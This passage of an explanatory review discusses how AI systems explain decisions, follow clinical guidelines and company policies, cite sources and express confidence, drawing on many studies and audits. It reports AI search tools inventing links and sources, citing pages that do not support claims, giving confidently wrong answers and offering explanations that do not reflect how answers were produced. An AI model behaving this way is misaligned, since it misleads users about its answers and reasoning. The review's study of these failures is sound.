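| 3. The customer wants a refund | 0.66 | 0.50 | Yes |

Multiplying gives 1 × 0 = 0 for label 1 and 1 × 1 = 1 for label 2, so the message goes to refunds. The explanation is that the product is faulty and the customer wants a refund.

If training had set the second threshold at 0.45 instead of 0.55, condition 2 would count as true and both products would equal 1. The formula doesn't specify which label to use in that case. Software that stops at the first matching rule would send the message to the safety team, while software that runs every rule and keeps the last result would send it to refunds. The published formula also attaches no condition to the "otherwise" label, so taken literally, that label always applies. The label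 needs the factor (1 − c₁c₂)(1 − c₁c₃), which is 1 only when both other rules fail.

An earlier version of the method did have a way to choose a path through the procedure. In *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media*, Roy, Gaur and colleagues (2022) weighted each path by the share of human annotators who had taken it, and picked the path with the highest value. If two of three annotators had followed a path, its weight was about 0.67.

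With the lower threshold, the explanation would include the statement that the product is dangerous, although the customer wrote nothing like that. An employee could spot this by reading the message, much as a user can spot a false triple.

PK-iL learns one threshold per condition by searching for the values that give the lowest error on labelled examples, so six or nine numbers control the decision. Anyone could read them all, but no expert could tell whether 0.50 would be better than 0.55, because these values have no meaning in retail or medicine. Similarity is also a weak test of truth. The message "This kettle is perfectly safe" might well score higher on condition 2 than the customer's complaint, because it is about safety.

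### Tests on mental health posts

Roy and colleagues tested PK-iL on assessing depression with PRIMATE, a set of online posts that annotators had checked against the PHQ-9. For suicide risk, they used the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), which clinicians use to assess how serious a person's risk is.

They had to build their own suicide-risk data because the existing labels for 448 Reddit posts didn't record which conditions had led to them. Several language models compared each post with the six conditions, using a fixed similarity threshold of 0.5, and the software proposed a label. Three experts then kept or corrected it. They corrected 235 labels, or 52%, and noted the conditions that justified each correction. Similarity with a fixed threshold therefore gave the wrong label more than half the time, even though seeing the proposed label first may have made the experts more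 inclined to accept it. The 235 corrected posts became the new dataset.

Adding the procedure improved the language models' accuracy by up to 14% on the suicide-risk data and up to 23% on PRIMATE. The most accurate system on both datasets used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, instead of similarity. The researchers asked the model about each condition, then applied the rule to its answers. This suggests keeping the written rule but dropping the learned thresholds.

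The researchers also asked experts how often they found the explanations beneficial. The answer was 70% of the time for PK-iL, which labels short passages of a post with the conditions they meet, and 47% for highlights of the words the original model had attended to. The paper's abstract presents these figures as agreement with users, but the comparison wasn't fair. The experts had helped to build the dataset, and the researchers told them that humans had written PK-iL's explanations and language models had produced the others. This was meant to control for bias, but it probably favoured PK-iL. In the 30% of cases that the experts didn't find beneficial, the models had trouble telling casual remarks, such as an exaggerated complaint about a boring class, from serious ones.

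### Rules that differ from the questionnaires

PK-iL labels a post as depression if it meets any one of the nine PHQ-9 conditions, which is not how clinicians score the questionnaire. The patient who has barely slept for three weeks, perhaps because of a new baby, meets the condition about sleep, so the post would get the label. On the PHQ-9, sleeping badly nearly every day scores 3 out of 27, well below the usual cut-off of 10. A clinician who saw "trouble sleeping" next to the sentence would find the explanation familiar and accurate, even though the depression label wouldn't follow from the PHQ-9.

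The suicide-risk rules have more serious faults. PK-iL assigns its most severe label, "attempt", only if a post meets all six conditions, starting with a wish to be dead. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Patil, Tao and Gedhu, 2025) reproduces the real screener, which always includes the sixth question, about attempts and preparations, even if the person has answered no to the question about suicidal thoughts. A yes to that sixth question about the past three months indicates high risk on its own. Under PK-iL's rules, a post that described a recent attempt but expressed no wish to be dead would get no label.

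The third and fourth conditions also contradict each other, because the third describes suicidal thoughts without intent to act and the fourth describes thoughts with some intent. The two most severe labels require a post to meet both, which is impossible if the conditions are read literally. A similarity score can pass both because their wording is nearly the same, so the rule may work only because its test for each condition is loose. The 2022 version was closer to the screener. It had separate branches for yes and no, and one of its sample paths went from question 2 straight to question 4.

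An explanation in clinical terms is easier for a clinician to check. It also gains credibility from its association with a validated scale, and most readers would assume the system had applied the scale as written.

Newer models can answer the screener's questions directly. Patil and colleagues gave five of them 1,200 posts and asked for a comment on each question and a severity level from 0 to 6. The models matched the human raters' level for 60% to 73% of the posts, and most errors were between adjacent levels. Because the models answer item by item, anyone who knows the screener can easily find some of the errors and see which answer to correct. In one post, a person mentioned a suicide attempt in the previous year. Gemini 1.5 Pro listed it under the question about suicidal thoughts, answered the question about attempts by noting that there was no current preparation, and rated the post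 two levels lower than three of the other models did. The researchers advised using such systems to assist human judgment, not replace it, and this advice still holds even though these models are well behind current ones.

### Rewarding a model for following a guideline

A system can also use a guideline to influence a model without executing the guideline. *Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems* (Gaur and Sheth, 2023) proposes one such framework, CREST (consistency, reliability, explainability, safety and trust). It combines several language models with an evaluator that contains expert knowledge, such as the PHQ-9. During training, the evaluator rewards the models for text that fits this knowledge and penalises them for text that doesn't.

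Gaur and Sheth give the example of a person who has trouble concentrating on a newspaper or the television at weekends. A model without an evaluator might give general tips about avoiding distractions. A model with one would learn to ask further questions, for instance about sleep, because difficulty concentrating is a symptom listed in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. When Gaur and Sheth asked GPT-3.5 the same worried question about relationships and panic attacks in different wordings, 6 of 20 replies were unsafe. A fixed procedure should make replies more consistent by leading to the same next question however the person phrases the problem.

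In a preliminary test on PRIMATE, CREST did 6% better than GPT-3.5 at judging which PHQ-9 questions a post answered, and 21% better on a measure of how closely its own questions resembled those in the PHQ-9. The 21% gain is less impressive than it looks, because the evaluator rewards something close to this resemblance. A model that has learned to sound like the PHQ-9 may still reach its conclusion another way, and its explanation would not show this.

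Gaur and Sheth expect user-level explanations to let people reduce their oversight of a system. That would be reasonable if the system had to follow the guideline, but a reward only makes it more likely to do so.

### Reasoning written as a program

One way to make sure that a computer follows the steps is to have it run them. In the method known as program-of-thought, a language model writes its reasoning as a short program, and an ordinary interpreter executes it. For the patient who can't sleep, a model might write this, using an invented clinic's rule for referrals:

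```
answers = [1, 1, 3, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0]
total = sum(answers)
refer = total >= 10 or answers[8] > 0
```

The first line holds the model's scores for the nine PHQ-9 questions. The second adds them up, which gives 7. The third refers the patient if the total is at least 10 or if the ninth answer, about thoughts of self-harm, is above zero. (The count starts at 0, so `answers[8]` is the ninth answer.) Neither condition is met, so the patient is not referred.

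Like a database query, the program is a faithful explanation of the steps the computer ran, which here are the last two lines. A clinician can change the fourth score from 2 to 3 and see that the result doesn't change. But the program doesn't show how the model turned the patient's words into the numbers in the first line. The third line could also misstate the clinic's rule. If the model left out the part about self-harm, the program would still run without an error, and most patients would get the same result as before.

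Most patients can't read code, so someone has to present it in another form. At least one experiment has tested whether program-like explanations help people catch errors. A model that writes a new program for every patient could also apply a slightly different rule to each. An organisation can avoid this by translating its policy into code once and having people check the translation before anyone relies on it.

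### Company policies as logic

*Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) describes a system that works this way.

1. A language model translates the written policy into a logic program, which contains its facts, conditions, exceptions and outcomes.
2. It also produces a schema, a list of the facts that the program needs to know about a case.
3. For each new question, a language model extracts those facts from the user's words. It sees the schema but not the full policy, so it has little opportunity to decide the case itself.
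4. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, determines the outcome.

A shop's policy might allow returns within 30 days except for opened software. The logic program would grant a refund if the purchase is recent enough and there is no evidence of opened software. If the customer never mentions the packaging, the solver grants the refund on the assumption that the exception doesn't apply. Such defaults let the system answer incomplete questions, but an explanation should state the assumption, because the customer may be the only person who knows whether it is true. The translation into a logic program is also a weak point because, according to the paper, it may not cover the whole policy. Some of the paper's test policies had known gaps.

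Logic can also be used to check an answer that a chatbot has already written. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) trains models to translate questions and answers about a policy into SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic solvers, so that a solver can test whether the answer complies. This can catch an answer that breaks the policy, but a proof that an answer complies may not reflect how the chatbot produced it.

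*interwhen* (2026) uses software to check a model's partial reasoning trace against a policy. A language model writes code to check each rule, along with a map of when to run each check. To make the code more reliable, the model first writes a precise specification of the rule. It then writes the code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with a proof that the code matches the specification.

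That is a strong guarantee, but it doesn't cover whether the specification matches the original policy. If the policy counts 30 days from delivery and the specification counts them from purchase, the proof will still succeed, and the system will refuse some valid returns with explanations that follow the specification perfectly. Someone has to compare the specification with the original text, and a short rule in plain words is much easier to compare than a proof.

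### Models that read clinical guidelines

Current models can read long documents, so the simplest approach is to give them the guideline and ask them to follow it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5.2 extract decision paths from 2,274 clinical guidelines and write a fictional patient for each path, which gave more than 42,000 cases. They then gave 16 models the guideline and the patient's details for 7,458 of these cases, and each model had to write out its steps and its decision.

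The researchers scored each model's steps against the guideline's. A judge model rated how well pairs of steps matched, from 0 to 1, and an algorithm found the best alignment that kept both lists in order. The cost of a path is the average mismatch along that alignment:

$$\text{PCC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{i_k, j_k}$$

K is the number of aligned pairs, and D is one minus the rating for a pair. If a model's three steps aligned with the guideline's three and the pairs were rated 1, 0.5 and 0.9, the mismatch would be (0 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or 20%. In a test on 200 pairs of paths, this measure matched people's judgments of which path was better 90% of the time.

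GPT-5.4 followed the guidelines most closely, with a deviation score of 28%, but made the right decision in only 63% of cases. Qwen3-235B made the right decision most often, in 76% of cases, but had a deviation score of 41%. Models could therefore reach the right decision while skipping steps, adding unnecessary ones or taking them in the wrong order. A clinician who read such an answer might reject the correct recommendation because its justification departed from the guideline, or might learn the wrong procedure.

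When the models had to ask for the patient's details one question at a time, as they would in a real conversation, the best result fell to 45% (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Real patients don't arrive with a summary of everything the guideline requires, so this lower figure is more relevant to a chatbot for patients. Newer models would probably do better at both tasks.

### One question at a time

*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives the model less freedom. The system converts a guideline into a decision tree, which the researchers check by hand. Software then follows the tree and asks a language model one yes-or-no question at each point, such as whether the patient has a sudden, severe "thunderclap" headache. For criteria such as "at least two of these three features", the model judges each feature separately and the software counts how many are present. The system logs every question,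 answer and branch, so a reader can reconstruct the whole decision.

Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4o on invented patients with headaches, lower back pain or possible prostate cancer. The system missed none of the patients who needed a referral. It was much worse at finding the exact path through the guideline, with F1 scores of 0.47 out of 1 for headaches, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer. With the headache guideline, it had trouble with negation, such as a note that a patient lacks a certain symptom. The prostate guideline was easier because blood tests give the model numbers to compare.

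The perfect record on referrals is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all 99 back-pain patients needed a referral and a system that referred everybody would have scored just as well on them. The lower scores matter more for explanations, because a patient may be correctly referred for the wrong reason. A doctor could see that reason in the log, and if it listed "thunderclap headache: yes" for a patient with no such history, the doctor would know which answer to change.

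### Leaving the guideline to ordinary code

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, separate reading from deciding more strictly. Their system, MedDEx, works in three stages:

$$(\hat{s}, e) = M(\text{READ}, x, P), \qquad O = R\bigl(\hat{s} \cup F(e)\bigr), \qquad y = M(\text{WRITE}, x, s, G_O)$$

In the first stage, the language model reads the patient's record, fills in a form with the conditions used in the guideline, and collects any raw evidence that needs a calculation. In the second stage, ordinary code does the calculations, such as working out a cancer's stage from the tumour's size and spread, and adds the results to the form to give the complete patient state. The rules then select the permitted options. In the third stage, the model writes a treatment plan from the part of the guideline that covers those options. Coding assistants drafted the rules,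 and the researchers tested and reviewed them before the experiments.

In the most useful experiment, the code and a small language model received the same information about lung cancer patients, including the correct stage, and had to choose each patient's scenario from the guideline. The code agreed with the scenario in the clinicians' own plans 79.9% of the time. The model agreed 59.5% of the time when the prompt contained the guideline's rules word for word, 58.3% when it was asked to reason step by step, and 35.4% with nine worked examples added. Since the inputs were identical, the model's errors came from applying the rules rather than from misreading the patient. Some of the code's disagreement with the plans may come from clinicians who had good reasons to depart from the guideline.

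But the code's output depends on the quality of its inputs. In another test, agreement fell from 67.0% to 24.7% when the rules received a free-text summary and a stage predicted by the model instead of a completed form and a calculated stage. Even the full system identified the exact cancer stage for only 27% of the English records in one set of results. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones would probably read the records better and might also apply the rules better.

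An explanation from such a system could therefore be entirely faithful about the rule but wrong about the patient. This is probably the better kind of error for a doctor, because the form is short and uses the doctor's own concepts, and the doctor often knows more about the patient than the record contains. If the form gives the wrong tumour size, the doctor can correct it and rerun the rules immediately. However, the rules can't explain everything in the final plan, because when they permit several treatments, the language model picks one without a written procedure for choosing.

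A system can also record the steps of a decision without following a fixed rule at each step. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a probability for every option at each step of a patient's assessment. It diagnosed 86.5% of 546 emergency admissions correctly, in a median of 2.2 seconds. Agents built on language models scored between 86.1% and 91.7% but took more than 90 seconds. In the four cases where the system was confident and wrong, the researchers traced each decision to a single imaging report, which a doctor could reread. But a probability shows which option the system favoured without showing why, so this kind of record is less informative than a rule the doctor already knows.

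### Training a procedure into the model

Running code alongside a model is awkward in an open conversation, and some researchers want the model itself to learn the procedure. *MedGuideX* (2026) converts guideline recommendations into decision trees and then into executable functions, checks them, and uses them to train a language model in the guidelines' logic. The trained model can answer questions without the functions, but it may not follow them, so the user can no longer be sure that the stated steps produced the answer.

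Such training works only if a model can learn a procedure in one form and use it in another. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, using planning problems expressed in ordinary language, as graphs, and as code. In a simple example, boiling water takes 10 minutes, chopping vegetables takes 5, and cooking takes 8 and can start only when both are done. The shortest possible time is 18 minutes, because someone can chop while the water heats. In all three forms, the procedure is to find the longest chain of steps that depend on one another.

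Models trained only on graphs or only on code became good at problems in that form but did not reliably improve at the same problems in ordinary language. After training on graphs, one model added up all the times, which in the example would give 23 minutes. The order of training made a large difference. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 78% of the ordinary-language problems after training on graphs first and language second, 43% with the order reversed, and 70% after the same amount of training on language alone.

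These experiments show that success on the coded version of a guideline is poor evidence of success with patients, so developers should test a trained model on the kind of language its users write. Lin and colleagues tested only small models, leaving out larger ones because those already did fairly well without extra training. The results therefore don't show that a current commercial model would fail to apply a coded guideline in conversation.

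Rewording the problems in African American Vernacular English lowered the best small model's score from 78% to 57%, although every step and duration stayed the same. Dialect can't directly change the result of code that executes a procedure, but it can still affect how the model reads the user's words and fills in the form.

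## The view that users need sources and confidence more than explanations

Supporters of a fourth proposal think that users deciding whether to act on an answer benefit most from a source they can check it against and a fair estimate of how likely it is to be right. Someone who asks a chatbot an everyday question usually has no guideline to compare the answer with and little interest in how the model works.

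Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes and reveals any error, and acting on a wrong answer wastes half an hour. If the chatbot is right with probability p, skipping the check wastes 30 × (1 − p) minutes on average, so checking saves time on average whenever p is below about 93%. If a mistake would waste only ten minutes, the threshold drops to 80%. A good source shortens the check and a good confidence estimate supplies p, both without the user needing an explanation of the model's reasoning.

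### Explanations that make checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. One of its examples is a program that reports whether there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the user has to solve the maze or trust the program. If the program draws its path, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a path. But a faulty path doesn't prove that no other path exists. And if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them probably won't help much.

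Highlighting text can work as an explanation for one question and fail for another. A user who asks where Einstein was born can confirm the answer, Ulm, from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia. But in another of Fok and Weld's examples, a program wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The highlights look convincing, even though the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible.

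Fok and Weld reviewed experiments on 29 decision tasks, looking for cases where a person and a program together did better than either alone. In 24 of the tasks, the explanations did not let people verify the answer. There was no such gain in 21 of these, and in the other three, showing only the program's recommendation and confidence also produced the gain. In all five tasks where the explanations did allow verification, the person and program together did better than either alone. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already available when they did so.

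If people can recognise correct answers, even an inaccurate program can help them. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies images with 80% accuracy and gets suggestions from a program that is right 10% of the time. This person would reach 82% accuracy (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80) by accepting the correct suggestions and classifying the remaining images alone.

Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out their reasons afterwards, and those reasons can still help someone else check it. By this standard, a path through a knowledge graph is a good explanation because the user can look up its facts. A list of word scores is usually a poor one, even if it is perfectly faithful. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults and may help users learn over time what a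 system can do.

Fok and Weld also think that no explanation makes most decisions easy to verify, which limits what sources can achieve. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, so the user has to rely on how often the system has been right. Fok and Weld therefore object to judging reliance only by whether the answer turned out to be correct. If a person is right 60% of the time and a program 99.999% of the time, accepting the program's answer is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Counting accepted errors is still useful for scoring an experiment, but users can't follow a rule to reject wrong answers without knowing which ones are wrong.

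### Teaching people which tasks to delegate

A camera's automatic exposure usually works well but often fails in snow. Fok and Weld point out that experienced photographers know this and override the automatic setting. They can do so without understanding the light meter.

González Barman, Wood and Pawlowski (2024), in *Beyond transparency and explainability*, make a similar case for language models, comparing users with drivers who know the rules of the road but not how the engine works. An explanation might correctly show which words in a request most affected a summary, but the user still wouldn't know whether the summary was complete or how to get a better one. A guideline could warn that a model may not take in all of a very long document and advise the user to submit it in parts.

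González Barman and colleagues also suggest looking for contradictions and suspicious sources, and treating legal or medical answers as a starting point to verify with a professional. They suggest that teachers could have students compare a text with a chatbot's summary and find what the summary left out. They want guidelines to suit particular users and tasks, to appear in the chatbot's interface, and to reduce the severity of mistakes as well as their number. They also want evidence that each guideline works, but they offer none for their own examples.

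Such rules can go out of date quickly. A list of tasks that models couldn't do in 2024 would mislead people today. Odd phrasing, another warning sign that González Barman and colleagues suggest, is probably less useful now that models write better. They expect guidelines to change with the technology and think research on explanations could inform the guidelines. But even an up-to-date guideline covers a type of task rather than a particular answer.

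### How a chatbot attaches citations

When a chatbot searches the web, software usually labels each retrieved passage with a number or address. The model can then write these labels as it answers, predicting them token by token like the rest of the text. Alternatively, software can add citations afterwards by splitting the answer into claims and linking each to the passage that matches it best. A model can also write a reference without searching, using what it learned in training, but invented sources are most likely in this case.

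Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, used a system that extracts short pieces of information from the retrieved passages and builds the answer from them, which makes it easier to track where each piece came from.

With the more common citation methods, a model may recall an answer and then cite a page that happens to agree with it. On this view, this hardly matters as long as the page exists and supports the answer.

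### Citations that fail

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Jørn Utzon, who was born in Copenhagen, won the competition to design the Sydney Opera House in 1957," and cites one web page. The page might not exist, or it might deal only with the building's acoustics. It might also support only part of the sentence, confirming the competition win without mentioning Utzon's birthplace. A user who found the date of the competition there might well assume that the rest was right too.

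Invented sources have become rare in at least some settings. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) describes an audit of 4,863 citations by AI agents working on biomedical questions, of which about 35, or 0.7%, were fabricated. Most of the tested models almost never invented a reference. The exception was GLM-5.1, which invented about 15% of its citations. Many of these were clinical trial registration numbers that it produced from its training knowledge.

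But 15.9% of the real citations did not support the claims they accompanied. Checking only whether each reference existed would have missed all of these. The figure may be somewhat too high, because the judge, also GLM-5.1, read only titles and abstracts, and some papers may support the claims in their main text.

Partial support is a particular problem for "deep research" tools, in which several AI agents search, take notes and write a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) has a label for sentences that draw on several earlier notes but cite the sources of only some of them. In two of the three systems it examines, the main problem was invented content early in the process and citation errors later, as material passed from agent to agent.

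A citation can also be in the wrong place. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared chatbots' claims with the pages the chatbots had found. For most claims that had any support, the support was on the page cited for that claim. For a substantial share, it was on a page cited elsewhere in the reply, and for others it was on a page the chatbot had found but never cited. Some claims had no support on any of the pages. A user who opens the attached link and finds no support there can't tell whether the citation is misplaced or the claim is invented.

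Finally, the source may be wrong. If a web page wrongly gives Aalborg as Utzon's birthplace, a chatbot that repeats this and cites the page gives a supported but false answer. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

### Audits of AI search engines

In the best-known early audit, from March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave excerpts to eight AI search tools, making 1,600 queries in total. Each tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results, so the task should have been easy. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation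 Problem* reports that the tools rarely declined when they couldn't answer accurately. They invented links and cited copies of articles instead of the originals. The paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones.

A larger study, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), followed in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of more than 3,000 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious problems with sourcing (Çıtak, 2026).

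The most recent audit covers Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), from May, found that the summaries cited credible sources but that nearly one claim in nine had no support. Petrova (2026) still reported this figure in November, in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*. If unsupported claims occur independently, a five-claim summary has about a 45% chance of containing at least one. Many of these claims may be true, but users can't confirm them from the sources provided.

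The three audits measured different things, so they don't show how much citations improved between 2025 and 2026. They do suggest that users should use citations to check claims, because a cited source may not support the claim it's attached to.

### Three ways to estimate confidence

When a source is missing or takes too long to read, a confidence estimate can help the user decide whether to look further. Developers can obtain one in several ways.

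The most direct is to use the model's token probabilities. If the answer "Jørn Utzon" takes three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the probability of the whole answer a to question q is their product:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_i P(w_i \mid q, w_{<i}) = 0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 \approx 0.68$$

Here wᵢ is one token of the answer, and w with subscript < i stands for the tokens before it. Long answers get low scores simply because they have more tokens, so developers often use the average per token, which is about 0.88 here.

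The score a model gives an answer measures the probability of its wording, which can differ from the probability that the answer is true. A model that gives 0.55 to "Copenhagen" and 0.40 to "København" is nearly certain of the city, but neither score shows this. With reasoning traces, the score can instead overstate the model's certainty. Once a trace contains "Utzon was born in Aalborg", the model will probably give "Aalborg" a score close to 1 in the final answer, however uncertain it was before it wrote that sentence.

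Users can also ask a chatbot how sure it is, without any special access to the model. But the model generates a reply such as "95%" the same way it generates the answer, by predicting one token after another. Training can bring these figures closer to the model's real accuracy, but a user can't tell from the number alone whether it has.

A third method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If nine out of ten replies give an architect's birthplace as Copenhagen and one gives Aalborg, the confidence is 90%. Software has to recognise different wordings of the same answer, and ten replies take about ten times as much computation as one. The method works well for detecting guesses that vary, but it misses consistent errors. A model that always guesses the capital would give the same wrong answer all ten times for an architect born elsewhere in Denmark.

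### Calibration, with an example

Confidence estimates are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. Of all the answers with a confidence of 80%, for example, 80% should be correct. For every confidence level c, this means

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 200 questions about architects' birthplaces and gets these invented results:

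| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 10 points |
| 70% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 5 points |
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

The chatbot is overconfident at the top of the scale and slightly underconfident at the bottom. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of answers. Here it is (100 × 10 + 60 × 5 + 40 × 5) / 200, or 7.5 percentage points.

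The overconfidence would waste the time of a user who checks only answers marked below 93%. That user would accept an answer marked 95% without checking it, although such answers are right only 85% of the time. Accepting one wastes 4.5 minutes on average, while checking it would take two.

To be useful, confidence estimates have to be well calibrated and also separate answers that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. The chatbot got 146 of the 200 answers right, or 73%. If it had marked every answer "73%", it would have been perfectly calibrated on this test but wouldn't have helped users decide which answers to check.

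An average can also hide differences between topics. The 100 answers marked 95% might include 70 about famous architects, of which 68 are correct (97%), and 30 about obscure ones, of which 17 are correct (57%). The 95% figure would then be about right for users asking about famous architects but would badly mislead those researching obscure ones.

### What people make of a confidence score

Even a well-calibrated confidence score only helps people who understand it. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight regular users of AI. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already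 verified the answer, so they didn't need to check it. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine, either correctly or incorrectly. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach".

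People barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and incorrect answers 3.63. One incorrect answer allowed up to 7,400 mg a day of a blood pressure drug, about three times the maximum in the correct version. The confidence displays changed ratings by about the same amount, from 3.62 for answers shown with low confidence to 3.77 for those shown with high confidence.

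The researchers attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers, so the displays didn't indicate which answers were correct. The experiment doesn't show whether accurate confidence scores would help people. It does suggest that people give some weight to a score even when it is meaningless, which makes bad calibration a risk. When participants learned which answers were correct, the differences between the types of display disappeared. Trust fell more among people shown high confidence than among those shown low confidence, so a company that exaggerates its chatbot's confidence may lose users' trust later.

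The differences between displays were small. Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but in the experiment people trusted answers with percentages less than those with simple labels or source icons. Participants only rated screenshots, so the study can't show which display leads to better decisions.

A more detailed display can highlight the words where the model's uncertainty is highest. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a 400-person experiment that compared such highlighting with a permanent disclaimer and with advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones.

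### Sources shown beside the answer

Łajewska and Balog tested whether information about sources helps people recognise the better of two answers. They showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to 30 questions. One answer in each pair covered the question well, using relevant passages. The other covered only one aspect or was generated without any passages. Participants chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing extra information about both, such as links from statements to sources or a note about what an answer left out.

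Participants preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons at first and in 165 with the extra information. The improvement is large, but the conditions were favourable, since the notes were always truthful and sometimes almost gave away the solution, for example by stating that an answer had "no traceable origin". Even so, participants failed to choose the better answer in 45% of the comparisons. Some preferred the weaker one because it was clearer or more practical, and several considered sources irrelevant to matters of opinion. Six participants supplied 60% of the judgments, so the result depends heavily on a few people.

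The most detailed display is PaperTrail, which Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built for questions about scientific papers. It works in four steps.

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model extracts claims from each paper, and software finds the sentences that support them.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model splits the answer into claims in the same way.
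3. The system selects the papers' claims that are relevant to the question and matches them with the claims in the answer.
4. The user sees which of the answer's claims have a match, which evidence may lack support, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer left out.

Omissions are hard to notice with ordinary citations, because a citation can only accompany something the chatbot wrote. The matching is imperfect. In tests against two existing sets of claims, the extraction step recovered 62% of one set and 88% of the other.

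Twenty-six NASA researchers used PaperTrail for one editing task and a version with ordinary source links for another. In each task, they had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word AI-written text about four papers on Mars exploration. Their trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary links. But they kept about the same amount of the AI's text in both tasks. On a scale where 1 means no changes, the averages were 0.75 and 0.73, a difference that chance could easily explain.

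Lower trust did not lead to noticeably more editing. Many participants blamed the time limit and the slow system, which took about 90 seconds to answer, and they rated PaperTrail as harder to use. The measure counted changed words, whether or not they corrected errors. One important correction would barely affect the score, so PaperTrail might have improved the texts without the study detecting it. With only 26 people and large differences between them, the study also can't rule out a modest effect on editing.

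### Do users open the sources?

One objection is that sources are useless if people don't read them. One user interviewed by Warren and colleagues admitted to skipping sources when in a rush. In their survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI, about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. An unopened source can even do harm by making an answer look better researched than it is. Another interviewee said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

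*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment on letting users check an AI's answers with one click. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people try a new AI health assistant that gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some people saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, some could click if they wanted to, and the rest had no way to check.

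The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, and nearly half clicked when verification was optional. Those who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of the optional button. The button also led to a ready-made check, which takes far less effort than reading a cited article, so a smaller share of users would probably follow ordinary links.

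Sources can be worthwhile even if only some people use them. Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong, that users check half of all answers, and that a check reveals four in five errors. Wrong answers that users accept then fall from 10% to 6% of all answers. With a good confidence score, users could catch more errors with the same number of checks by focusing on the answers most likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues' experiment found less overreliance when answers came with sources, which also suggests that sources can help despite the effort of checking them.

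The best reply to the objection is to reduce the effort. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred short source excerpts, placed close to the claims they supported, to links they had to open. PaperTrail also offered excerpts, but with so much other information around them that one participant found the screen cluttered. For a simple question, one sentence from a biography of Utzon under the answer "Copenhagen" would be enough. Ordinary software should copy that sentence from the page, because a language model asked to quote it could change the wording.

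## Does the stated reason match what produced the answer?

A chatbot asked where Jørn Utzon was born can answer "Copenhagen" and show a sentence from a biography that it didn't use to produce the answer. Fok and Weld would see little harm in that, because the user can still check the birthplace. Sun, who warns that unfaithful explanations hide a model's failures, would object that the user now has a false belief about how the chatbot works and may trust it too much on the next question.

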